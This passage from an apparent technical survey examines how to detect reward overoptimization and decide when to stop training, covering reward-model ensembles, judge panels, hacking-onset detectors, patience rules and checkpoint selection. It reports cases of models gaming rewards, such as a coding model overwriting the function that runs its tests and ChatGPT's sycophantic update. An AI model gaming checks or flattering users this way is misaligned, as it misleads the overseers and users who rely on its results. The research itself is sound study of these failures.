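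Ranking-based surrogates learn to put designs in the right order, for example by comparing pairs, instead of predicting each score. The order is enough for optimization because, if g is any increasing function, f̂ and g(f̂) have the same best design and their gradients point in the same direction. An error that changes only the scale of the scores therefore doesn't change the direction of ascent. Kim and colleagues report that ranking losses are more robust than squared error.

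However, ranking the measured designs correctly isn't enough to determine when to stop. The straight line in the one-dimensional example ranks every measured design perfectly, but following it still overshoots the peak. Rank-based scores also have no fixed scale, so a developer can't use an implausibly high prediction as a warning.

### How researchers set the count

In a 2025 review, Kim and colleagues still describe T as hard to choose without the true function. As approaches, they list fixed counts, methods whose developers report little sensitivity to T, and the classifier. Fixed counts are common in practice. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2023), which combines the gradients of several surrogates, fixes T at 200 and chooses the learning rate by inspecting plots of predicted score against steps.

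| Method | Steps | How the count was set | Role of true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent in Design-Bench | 200 | Fixed for all tasks | Final evaluation only, under the benchmark's rules |
| COMs | 50 | Fixed, equal to the count in training | Final evaluation and analysis of stability |
| Invariant representations | 50 | Fixed | Tuning strategies designed to work without them |
| Conflict-averse ensemble | 200 | Fixed, with the learning rate chosen from predicted scores | Tuning explicitly excludes them |
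| Classifier | Varies | Cutoff chosen by the user | Laboratory measurements to test the method |

None of these researchers report tuning T on the benchmark's true scores, but their counts may still depend on the benchmark. Design-Bench's tasks and scores are public, and a method with an unlucky fixed count is less likely to perform well enough for publication. The success of a count of 50 or 200 on these tasks may partly reflect this selection, so a developer with a new kind of design has little reason to copy it without also checking the step size and the distance traveled.

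Kim and colleagues also describe a stability metric that Qian and colleagues proposed in 2025. It scores a method on whether the designs at every step of the search, not only the last, beat the best design in the data. This favors methods that leave a wide margin for error in T. Computing the metric requires the true score of every intermediate design, so a developer can use it to choose a method on a benchmark but not to set T for a new protein.

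## Stopping when other learned models disagree

A single surrogate model's predictions can't show when to stop, because the search raises them at every step. A second model trained separately may have different mistakes. Optimizing against the first model exploits its mistakes but only some of the second's, so the second model's score may level off while the first's keeps rising.

How much the second score reveals depends on how similar the mistakes are. Treat each model's score for a policy as the policy's true quality plus an error. Suppose optimization has inflated the first model's error by Δ, and the two errors have the same spread and a correlation of ρ. The second model's error then rises by about ρΔ, and the gap between the two scores is

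(1 − ρ)Δ

The gap between the two models equals the whole inflation if their errors are unrelated, but it is zero if their errors are identical, however badly the policy exploits both.

### A vote among dynamics models

To decide when a round of policy training should end, Kurutach and colleagues take a vote among their K dynamics models. After every five policy updates, the algorithm estimates the returns of the new and the earlier policy inside each model and computes

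(number of models that give the new policy a higher return) / K

The round continues while this ratio is above 70%, so with five models the policy must improve in at least four. If it fails a check, the algorithm keeps training until the policy has failed for 25 updates, which covers five checks, and then goes back to collecting real data.

The vote is stricter when the models are less similar. If the policy has stopped improving and each estimate moves up or down at random, the vote passes 19% of the time with five independent models and half the time with five models whose estimates always move together.

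These models are quite similar, since they learn from the same data and differ only in their initial weights and the order of the training examples. The policy also trains on them, with a randomly chosen model predicting each simulated step. The vote can therefore catch a policy that has learned to exploit one or two of the models, but it misses a policy that exploits an error they all share. Performance improved as the ensemble grew from 1 model to 5, 10 and 20, especially on HalfCheetah and Ant. But that experiment changed the number of models used for training and for voting at the same time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the vote.

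### When validating on real performance is too cautious

A separate experiment does isolate it. Kurutach and colleagues kept the rest of the algorithm fixed, with five models, and compared six ways to validate the policy and end a round:

- the policy's return in the real environment, which only an oracle could supply
- the average return of the simulated training trajectories
- a fixed 50 updates
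- a fixed 5 updates
- the estimate of one model
- the vote of the whole ensemble

The vote performed well across the tasks. A well-chosen fixed number of updates also worked, but finding that number requires extra tuning. The vote has settings too (the 70% threshold, the interval and the patience), although the researchers used the same values on every task.

Surprisingly, the oracle was not the best stopping rule. Kurutach and colleagues call it over-cautious because it allowed little exploration, which led to a poor dynamics model. If optimization stops as soon as real return stalls, the policy stays close to states already in the data, and the next batch of real data resembles the last one. A policy optimized somewhat past that point collects data that corrects the model, as in MBPO.

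This argument applies only when another round of data collection follows. In the last round, or with a fixed dataset, overshooting yields no new data to correct the model, and the harm to the policy remains.

### Training and test reward models

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They optimized language-model policies against the "train" models, then scored the same policies with the "test" models as a second check. They describe human comparisons of policy snapshots as more rigorous, but slow and expensive.

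They used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, for both the policies and the test models. A reward model's scores have no absolute meaning, so they subtracted each model's average score on a common held-out set before comparing. In all cases the train and test models' scores agreed closely early in training and later diverged, with the train model giving the higher score. In the run they highlight, the scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples. That number is specific to their setup, which limited responses to 32 tokens, or about two dozen words.

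Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model. Small models were also poor for monitoring, since larger test models separated strong policies from weak ones more clearly.

A developer should watch for the peak of the second score and use a gap between the two scores only as an early warning. In the one-dimensional example from the background section, the prediction exceeds the true score by 0.15 at step 11, but the true score keeps rising until step 22. Even a perfect second model would therefore show a gap long before the best point.

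Bai and colleagues call these experiments inconclusive because the train and test models may fail in correlated ways. The data for both models came from the same crowdworkers, who mostly compared responses from 52-billion-parameter models. Their caution is supported by a later comparison, in which the reward model substantially overestimated the ratings that crowdworkers gave to snapshots of another policy. A good part of the discrepancy arose because, during training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had written, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with it. A second reward model that scores replies to the same training prompts would miss this difference too.

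### What makes reward models differ

Training reward models on different comparisons is one way to make them differ, but splitting the comparisons leaves each model with less data. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula for the accuracy of reward models on their helpfulness data, in which the number of comparisons D contributes 0.015·log D. By this formula, halving the data lowers accuracy by about one percentage point if the logarithm is natural, and by about half a point if it is base 10.

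In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained all five members of their ensemble on the full dataset. The members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of the final layer. That layer turns the language model's internal representation into a score. They decided against giving each member a smaller training set, citing higher validation loss and poorer performance.

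Reward models differ more deeply when they have different seeds for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles whose members differ in their pretraining seeds generalize better than those whose members differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, and that both do better than a single reward model. It also found that optimizing a policy against one reward model does not improve its score under another trained on the same data. Many scoring rules evidently fit the same comparisons, so even a second model with the same training data can be useful as a monitor.

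However, pretraining several language models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead used an ensemble whose members share everything except their final linear layers. In its initial experiments, this ensemble mitigated overoptimization as well as a full one. But the ensemble supplied the reward, so the result doesn't establish that such similar members would make good monitors of each other.

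### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found kinds of reward hacking that persisted even with different pretraining seeds, because all the reward models made similar errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this means for disagreement as a signal. Suppose judge j, which could be a reward model or a language model that grades responses, gives the score

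true quality + c + u_j

where c is an error common to all judges and u_j is the judge's own error. Averaging J judges leaves c untouched and divides the variance of the individual errors by J. The disagreement among the judges depends only on the u_j, because c cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Low disagreement therefore means either that the judges are right or that they are all wrong in the same way.

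If the judges' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging J judges reduces the error variance as much as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges would.

| Correlation ρ | 5 judges are worth | 20 judges are worth | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Estimating c requires information from outside the ensemble, because if every judge overrates a response by h, the scores are the same as if the response were better by h and the judges were right. A stronger judge can serve as an outside reference, but its random errors look just like an error shared by all the others. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two references with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge, and estimating the shared error from what the two have in common.

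The one-dimensional example shows that learned models can agree closely when both are badly wrong. If we fit one line through the origin to the measurements between 0 and 0.25, and another to those between 0.25 and 0.5, their slopes are 0.953 and 0.900, which differ much more than they would under a random split. At step 44, where the true score is 0.01, the lines predict 3.80 and 3.59. Both predictions have risen at every step, so a vote on whether the policy was improving would have been unanimous throughout, and the final disagreement of 0.21 is a small fraction of the error. Both predictions are wrong because a straight line cannot fit the true score, however the data are split.

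Software tests can share errors too. *EvilGenie* (2025) runs coding agents' programs on visible and held-out tests to check whether the agents cheat. In three cases, an agent found a shortcut that passed both sets because the problem's test cases were badly distributed. These were the only hacks on unambiguous problems that passed all the held-out tests, so the held-out tests still detected hacks well.

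### Keeping the monitor out of training

A monitor is most useful if the policy is never trained on its score. Kurutach and colleagues use the same dynamics models to train the policy and to monitor it, whereas Bai and colleagues use their test models only for monitoring. Coste and colleagues put all five reward models into the objective, for example by rewarding the policy with the lowest of the five scores, so no model is left out of training to act as a monitor. Averaging the five scores does not protect against c, because a policy that raises c raises every score.

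Repeated use weakens even a monitor that never enters the objective. Suppose a developer scores K checkpoints and keeps the best. The highest score tends to belong to a checkpoint that is good and also has a favorable error. For best-of-K selection among responses, Afrin and Shihab prove that the average overestimate of the selected response is at most

√(2v·ln K)

plus a constant offset for the prompt, where v bounds the size of the error in the average score. The same reasoning should apply to checkpoints, although their theorem doesn't cover them. With 20 candidates the limit is about 2.4 standard deviations of the error if the errors are normal, and with 200 it is about 3.3. Neighboring checkpoints resemble each other, so their errors are correlated and the real effect is probably smaller.

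The number of candidates grows quickly in practice. A developer who runs ten training jobs with different settings and picks among 20 checkpoints from each is choosing among 200 candidates. If the developer also adjusts the settings whenever the monitor's score is disappointing, later policies will be fitted to the monitor's errors, even though none of them trained on its score. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors remain centered on zero and equally well bounded given everything seen so far, a condition that optimization tends to break.

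Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If a monitor wrongly reports a decline in 5% of checks and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is 64%. Requiring three alarms in a row reduces that chance to about 0.2% but delays a justified stop by two checks. A final test on comparisons not used for stopping or tuning gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen checkpoint's score, but it can't correct a bad choice.

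### A panel of judges that only observes

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested monitors of this kind on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. During training, a language model called the verifier checked answers against the rubric and supplied the reward. The monitor was a panel of three stronger models from different companies, which credited a criterion only if all three agreed that the answer met it. The main policy had 7 billion parameters.

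With a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then leveled off. To track exploitation, the researchers measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria, those it had not credited at the previous checkpoint, that the whole panel rejected. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the scientific ones. With a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

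The verifier's own reward gave no reason to stop, because it peaked at or just before the last checkpoint in every run. HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, confirmed that the policy trained with the weak verifier had passed its best point. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

But the panel used the same rubric as the verifiers, so it shared the rubric's blind spots. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel's judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric to compare answers, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only about 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. A developer who stopped at the peak of the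 panel's rubric score would have kept training a model that the same judges, without the rubric, considered worse than the original.

### Finding the onset of hacking in training logs

To measure how late a detector is, researchers need to know when hacking began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to the judge, a bonus for one irrelevant feature such as self-praise or particular words, and recorded the score with and without it. They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the gap between the scores and the frequency of the feature among high-scoring answers had each passed a threshold. They repeated this with twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most common onset as the reference. Hacking appeared in six of eight runs. Features that already tended to accompany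 good answers early in training were generally exploited sooner.

Their detector is a language-model agent that reads prompts, responses, rubrics and the visible scores, but not the separate bonus. They compared it with several other detectors, including a fixed monitor that examines the policy's reasoning one training step at a time. The table gives the estimated onset for the best version of the agent and for the fixed monitor.

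| Task and bias | Reference onset (range) | Agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| Health, blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |

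The agent detected hacking in all six runs, with an average timing error of 20 steps. The fixed monitor missed hacking in half of the runs, and giving it the visible scores didn't help. General-purpose coding agents found hacking in every run but were less accurate about when it happened.

These errors don't measure how long a live stopping rule would take to detect hacking. The agent finds the onset by comparing early and late checkpoints and then narrowing the range, so it uses data from after the onset. During a run, it would have to wait for enough hacking to accumulate. All six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the detectors would stop a healthy run.

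*SimHack* (2026) tries to avoid the delay by using a small number of reference runs to predict the onset of hacking before training begins. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses exhibit hacking, which is late for a stopping rule. The predictions can help a developer choose training prompts that delay hacking.

The success of a detector that reads only logs appears to conflict with a proof by Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They consider a verifier that accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones. They compare a case in which all accepted responses are correct with one in which some are wrong, keeping the verifier and training algorithm the same. Training depends only on the verifier's verdicts, so the complete record of prompts, responses, rewards and gradients has the same distribution in both cases.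 A monitor that uses only this record therefore raises the alarm equally often in both, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Wang and colleagues' agent avoids this limit because it is a language model and has already learned that praising one's own answer doesn't make it better. The agent is therefore another learned judge, and it can make the same errors as the judge that supplies the reward.

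### Signals from inside a model

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, draw ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and compute how probable the policy finds each response with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [ln π(response | prompt) − ln π(response | prompt and rubric)], per token

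The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. If the policy starts learning tricks that satisfy the verifier but not the rubric, the gap should stop closing.

Across the four main runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and its peak fell within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The correlation is high partly because both quantities rise for much of training, and the distance between the peaks matters more for stopping. If the HealthBench score fell steadily after step 200, stopping 100 steps late would have lost about a tenth of the gain. Each configuration had only one random seed, and because the signal relies on the rubric, it misses whatever the rubric omits.

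A developer can also look for drift in a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. If the activations for later responses form a cluster far from those for the starting policy's responses, the policy is probably writing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Bai and colleagues used a related measurement, the Mahalanobis distance, to reject strange or harmful requests. It measures how far a point lies from a cloud of points, relative to the cloud's spread in each direction. A simplified variant separated harmful requests from ordinary ones better than the standard distance did, for every layer and model size they tried.

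That experiment classified users' requests and didn't track a policy during training. Distance in activation space, like the classifier's score for designs, doesn't measure the proxy's error. A policy can stay close to its starting point while exploiting a mistake that the reward model already makes on ordinary responses.

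## Checking occasionally against an expensive true measure

Learned models can share errors, so only the true measure can show whether a policy is still improving. In the one-dimensional example from the background section, a new measurement at step 33 would show which of the two possible true scores is correct, because one gives 0.75 there and the other about 2.3. The developer then needs to keep such checks few and time them well.

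### Kinds of check

The most direct check for a language model is to show people responses from two checkpoints to the same prompts and count which they prefer. If the true split is nearly even, the share measured from n votes has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, which is 2.5 percentage points for 400 votes and 1 point for 2,500. Telling two similar checkpoints apart therefore takes thousands of votes.

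Held-out benchmarks are much easier to run repeatedly, but each measures only part of what users want. A robot produces a true return every time it attempts its task, but it works in real time, and the return from a single attempt is a poor estimate of the average.

Developers who buy new comparisons during training, usually to update the reward model, can also use them as a check. They can count how often the reward model agrees with the new labels before it trains on them, since afterward the labels are no longer an independent test. Agreement near 50% means the reward model no longer ranks the policy's responses better than chance. This count doesn't show whether the policy has improved, because both responses in each pair usually come from the current policy. Measuring progress requires some pairs that compare a current response with one from an earlier checkpoint.

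### Where to place the checks

Coarse spacing between measurements loses little on a smooth curve. In the one-dimensional example, an engineer who measures every 11 steps gets scores of 0.75, 1.00 and 0.75, stops after the third measurement and keeps the design from step 22, which happens to be the peak. In the worst case, the nearest measured design is 5.5 steps from the peak and scores about 0.06 below the peak score of 1. Halving the interval cuts this loss to a quarter but doubles the number of measurements.

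Some declines are much more abrupt. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, trained a Qwen language model on coding problems where it could pass the tests by overwriting the function that ran them. In all observed runs, the model learned to do this within about 80 to 100 steps, and by then it did so 79% of the time in the evaluation environment. A developer who checked every 100 steps could see a normal model at one check and an established hack at the next.

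If the developer has saved checkpoints from a finished run, they can check them in any order. If the curve has one peak, they can measure two points inside the run, discard the end beyond the worse one, and repeat on what remains. With the right spacing, one earlier measurement can be reused at each stage, so each new check removes 38% of the remaining range. Eight checks narrow the peak's location to about 3% of the run, compared with 22% for eight evenly spaced checks.

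Noise limits how precisely this search can locate the peak. Halving the distance to the peak cuts the difference in score to a quarter, and detecting that smaller difference takes 16 times as many samples. The last few checks can therefore need far more samples than the earlier ones, for very little gain.

### Patience rules and their false alarms

During a run, a developer usually relies on a patience rule. To see how often noise alone produces the k declines in a row that trigger it, suppose that the true score is flat and each measurement has independent noise. All orderings of the scores are then equally likely. Any k + 1 successive scores fall in strict order with probability

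1/(k + 1)!

which is 1/6 for k = 2. A longer run offers more chances for this to happen. Of the 3,628,800 possible orderings of ten scores, only 822,041 contain no two successive declines, so the rule with k = 2 stops 77% of flat runs within ten checks. Counting orderings in the same way gives the other entries.

| Declines required | Stopped within 5 checks | Within 10 checks | Within 20 checks |
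|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 77% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 23% | 47% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 4% | 11% |

These figures depend only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the noise, so averaging more samples per check does nothing to prevent false alarms on a flat curve. A false alarm is harmless if the curve stays flat, but if the policy was on a plateau before another rise, stopping there misses the later improvement.

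The version of patience common in supervised learning, which counts checks without a new best score, triggers even more easily. On a flat curve, there is a one-in-three chance that neither the second nor the third score beats the first.

### Averaging and spacing

Averaging helps while the policy is improving. Let δ be the true improvement between checks and σ the standard deviation of the noise in one score. With normal noise, the chance that three given consecutive scores are in decreasing order drops from 17% at δ = 0 to about 1.6% at δ = σ and 0.03% at δ = 2σ.

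A developer can double δ/σ by taking four times as many samples per check, which quadruples the total number of samples, or by checking half as often, which halves it. Checking less often therefore protects against false alarms with fewer samples, but it delays stopping, because the rule needs k more intervals after the peak and each interval is longer. If the developer keeps every checkpoint, the delay wastes computation but doesn't harm the final policy.

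Scoring all checkpoints on the same prompts makes comparisons between them less noisy, because a hard set of prompts lowers every score by a similar amount. Kurutach and colleagues found that stopping as soon as real performance stalls can be too cautious in methods that go on to collect real data with the policy.

### Sequential tests

Human votes arrive one at a time, so the tally can be checked before voting ends. Repeating an ordinary test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches raises the false alarm rate to about 19%. A sequential test corrects for the repeated checks.

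A developer can test for a decline in quality by having raters compare the current checkpoint with the best earlier one. The developer keeps a running product that starts at 1, multiplying it by 1.1 whenever a rater prefers the older checkpoint and by 0.9 whenever a rater prefers the newer one, and concludes that quality has declined if the product reaches 20. If the newer checkpoint is at least as good, each vote leaves the product the same or smaller on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. This bound holds even if the developer checks the product after every vote.

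This test takes about 600 votes on average if raters prefer the older checkpoint 55% of the time, and about 200 if they prefer it 60% of the time. For a run with ten checks, raising the threshold to 200 keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%, but raises the average in the 55% case to about 1,060 votes. If the two checkpoints are equally good, the product may never reach the threshold, so the developer also needs to set a maximum number of votes.

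### EvalStop

*EvalStop* is the most explicit test of a patience rule for training a policy against a reward model, and it uses k = 2. It simulates 200 jobs on a cluster of 64 processors, and 80% of the jobs are this kind of training. The score curves are synthetic. In 60% of the reward-model runs, the true score peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then drops by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other 40%, it rises, with noise, to the end. The rule receives a score after every 15% of training and is not given the label that marks each run as falling or healthy.

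Precision is the share of stopped runs that had a peak. Recall is the share of runs with a peak that the rule stopped. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy runs that the rule stopped.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every reward-model run at a fixed point | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

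The patience rule also reduced the computation spent after the peak by about 22% compared with the same scheduler without early stopping.

The false-positive rates fit the other figures only if the healthy jobs include other kinds of fine-tuning, which the fixed rule never stops. The fixed rule stops all healthy reward-model runs, and the patience rule stops about 2% of them.

The 2% figure is far below the false alarm rate on flat curves. Checking at every 15% of training gives six or seven scores, enough for the same rule to stop 52% to 60% of runs on a flat curve. The simulator has no flat runs, because its healthy curves keep rising, and the noise is small compared with the rise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.12, precision fell to 81.1% and recall to 69.6%, partly because a single upward error resets the count of declines.

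More frequent checks saved more computation. Checking at every 5% of training saved 24.1% of the planned computation, compared with 9.9% at every 15% and 0.7% at every 30%. But *EvalStop* does not report precision for this experiment, and some of the saving may come from healthy runs that the rule cut short, because a healthy curve rises about a third as much between checks at 5% intervals as at 15% intervals. The choice of k involves the same trade-off. With k = 1 the rule stopped 127 jobs, although only about 96 would be expected to have a peak, and with k = 4 it stopped two.

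Precision also depends on how common peaks are. It was 89.1% when 20% of the reward-model runs had a peak, and by the same arithmetic it would be around 70% if 5% did. The true share of runs with peaks is unknown and probably varies a lot between setups. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of reinforcement learning on code in which models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models hack more often.

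*EvalStop* names replaying the rule on real training records as the main missing validation. A different trigger has been tested on real runs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model when MOP, a detector of reward hacking, raised an alarm. GPT-4, used as an approximation of the true measure, judged the results on two sets of prompts only after training, so its judgments didn't determine the stopping point. Early stopping gave substantially better results than full training against the same reward model, and also beat training with a KL penalty.

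### Choosing which policies to try

A patience rule uses the same amount of evaluation on every checkpoint, including the bad ones. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that chooses which policy to try next after each real trial. The method starts with a set of finished policies, which may differ in algorithm, settings or number of training steps, and a rough estimate of each one's return, computed from logged data.

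Their method assumes that policies that act alike earn similar returns. It models the unknown returns as jointly normal, with a correlation between policies i and j of

exp(−d(i, j)/ℓ)

Here d(i, j) is the average difference between the actions that the two policies choose in the same recorded states, and ℓ is a length that the method fits to the data. Such a model is called a Gaussian process. The estimate from logged data counts as one noisy observation of a policy's return, and each real trial counts as another. After every trial, the method updates all the estimates and next tries the policy with the highest value of

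estimated return + √(β · variance of the estimate)

where β sets how much uncertainty counts in a policy's favor. Policies that look good and policies that might be good both get trials.

Correlation between checkpoints saves trials because a trial of one also informs the estimate of the other. Suppose two checkpoints, A and B, have a correlation of 0.9 and the same prior estimate, and the prior variance of each and the noise variance of one trial are all 1. If a trial of A returns 1 more than expected, A's estimate rises by 0.5 and B's by 0.45. A's variance falls to 0.5 and B's to about 0.6.

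Konyushkova and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated control tasks and video games, with 50 or 200 candidate policies each. They measured regret, the gap between the return of the best candidate and that of the recommended one. Their method soon had lower regret than using the logged-data estimates alone or spreading trials evenly over all policies. On the simulated manipulation tasks, its regret was less than half that of the logged-data estimates within 100 trials. Increasing the number of candidates from 25 to 200 hardly affected its performance, because the extra policies resembled the existing ones. Poor logged-data estimates made the method perform worse, and with the worst estimates it would have done better without any.

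They also used the model to choose a number of training steps for a real robot that stacks objects. They fitted it to the results of 36 policies, predicted the returns of 69 checkpoints of the best one, and ran only the five most promising.

| Training steps | Return on the robot |
|---|---|
| 841,000 | 25.58 |
| 983,000 | 25.81 |
| 1,003,000 (previous best policy) | 24.59 |
| 1,143,000 | 25.33 |
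| 1,283,000 | 25.07 |
| 1,303,000 | 24.98 |

All five beat the previous best, by 1.6% to 5%, but the table has no error margins. The previous best also scored lower than checkpoints before and after it, including one only 20,000 steps earlier, and noise could produce such a dip. The researchers conclude only that the method might be useful for this task.

The similarity measure compares actions only in recorded states, so two checkpoints that have exploited a proxy can act almost identically there and very differently elsewhere. The model would then transfer a good result from one to the other. Konyushkova and colleagues also rely on the hardware for safety, assuming that a controller cuts off a dangerous policy before it does damage.

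### Letting the user set the limit during deployment

Instead of testing policies before deployment, a developer can let the operator move gradually away from familiar behavior. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a single policy network, LION, that takes a number λ between 0 and 1 as an extra input. Training maximizes the discounted sum over simulated steps of

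λ · (predicted reward) − (1 − λ) · (squared distance from the old policy's action)

The predicted reward is the lowest prediction from an ensemble of dynamics models. At λ = 0 the policy imitates the old controller, and at λ = 1 it optimizes only the predicted reward. Each training trajectory uses a random λ, usually near 0 or 1, because the extremes are harder to learn than the values in between.

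The operator then starts at λ = 0 and raises it in steps of 0.05. As soon as real performance drops below the previous best, the operator goes back one step. Every check happens in the real system, close to a setting that has already worked, and a correction requires no retraining.

On 16 datasets from a simulated industrial control problem, performance usually had a single maximum in λ. At the best λ, the policy matched or beat the leading earlier methods on 13 of the 16. Swazinna and colleagues then applied the stop-at-first-drop strategy to three datasets and compared the results with those from using the same strategy on MOPO, an offline method that penalizes uncertain predictions. For MOPO, they had to train a separate policy for each penalty.

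| Dataset | Final λ, LION | Return, LION | Return, MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad controller, 40% random actions | 1.0 | −102.4 | −107.2 |
| Mediocre controller, no random actions | 0.2 | −70.8 | −87.8 |
| Good controller, 60% random actions | 0.35 | −58.9 | −72.4 |

With MOPO, the strategy ended within one step of the starting penalty on all three datasets. Separately trained policies can behave very differently after a small change in the penalty, so an early drop in performance is a poor guide to the rest of the range. LION uses one network for all settings of λ, so its performance changes smoothly with λ.

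The strategy stops at the first measured drop, which makes it sensitive to noise. If the first increase in λ has no effect and each setting gets one noisy measurement, the operator has a 50% chance of measuring a drop and going back to λ = 0. Each setting therefore has to run long enough for the average return to settle, so the method suits systems in which a slightly worse policy does no lasting damage.

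### What developers report

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) gives one of the more specific accounts of overoptimization at a large developer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the model mostly with rule-based rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. When the researchers used a reward model for helpfulness, its score kept rising while the policy got worse at programming contest problems from the site Codeforces, which served as the held-out measure.

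Guo and colleagues responded by using preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use risked reward hacking. Over the full stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. The report describes the 400 steps as a fixed part of the recipe and mentions no run that was stopped or rolled back when a score fell. For tasks without a reliable reward, they generally limit reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps.

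OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the rollback of a released model. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT so agreeable that it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept this behavior in check.

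Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's benchmarks, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but none of the formal release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive user data. It completed the release on April 25, changed the model's instructions on April 27, and began reverting to the earlier version on April 28, which took about 24 hours.

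The user trial was close to the real setting, but it measured approval, which excessive agreement can raise. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It has also committed to blocking a launch over behavior problems that only testers' impressions reveal, even if the user trial looks good.

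## Choosing among saved checkpoints from logged data

Every check in the previous section uses the true measure at least a few times. When even a few live trials would be too dangerous or too slow, a developer who has a log of an earlier policy's actions and rewards can train well past the likely peak, save checkpoints along the way, and use the log to pick one afterwards. Training too long then wastes only computation, and picking a checkpoint requires only ranking them, not estimating their exact returns.

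Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that another policy collected. The three main methods are reweighting the logged data, fitting a new critic to it, and testing how consistent an existing critic is with it.

### Importance sampling

Let π_b be the policy that collected the log and π the checkpoint under evaluation. Importance sampling gives each recorded trajectory the weight

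w = [π(a₀|s₀)/π_b(a₀|s₀)] · [π(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁)] · …, with one factor per step

and estimates J(π) as the average of w·G over the log. A trajectory that the checkpoint would produce twice as often as π_b counts double. The environment's own transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the method needs no model of the environment. The estimate is correct on average as long as π_b sometimes takes every action that π takes.

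The problem is that the weights can vary widely. Suppose there are two actions, π_b picks each half the time, and the checkpoint picks the better one 75% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability under π_b. The average factor is 1, but the average squared factor is 1.25, so after H steps the variance of the weight is 1.25^H − 1. Dividing the number of logged trajectories by the average squared weight tells us roughly how many trajectories from the checkpoint itself would be as informative.

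| Steps H | Variance of the weight | What 10,000 logged trajectories are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 1,074 |
| 20 | 86 | 115 |
| 50 | 70,064 | 0.14 |

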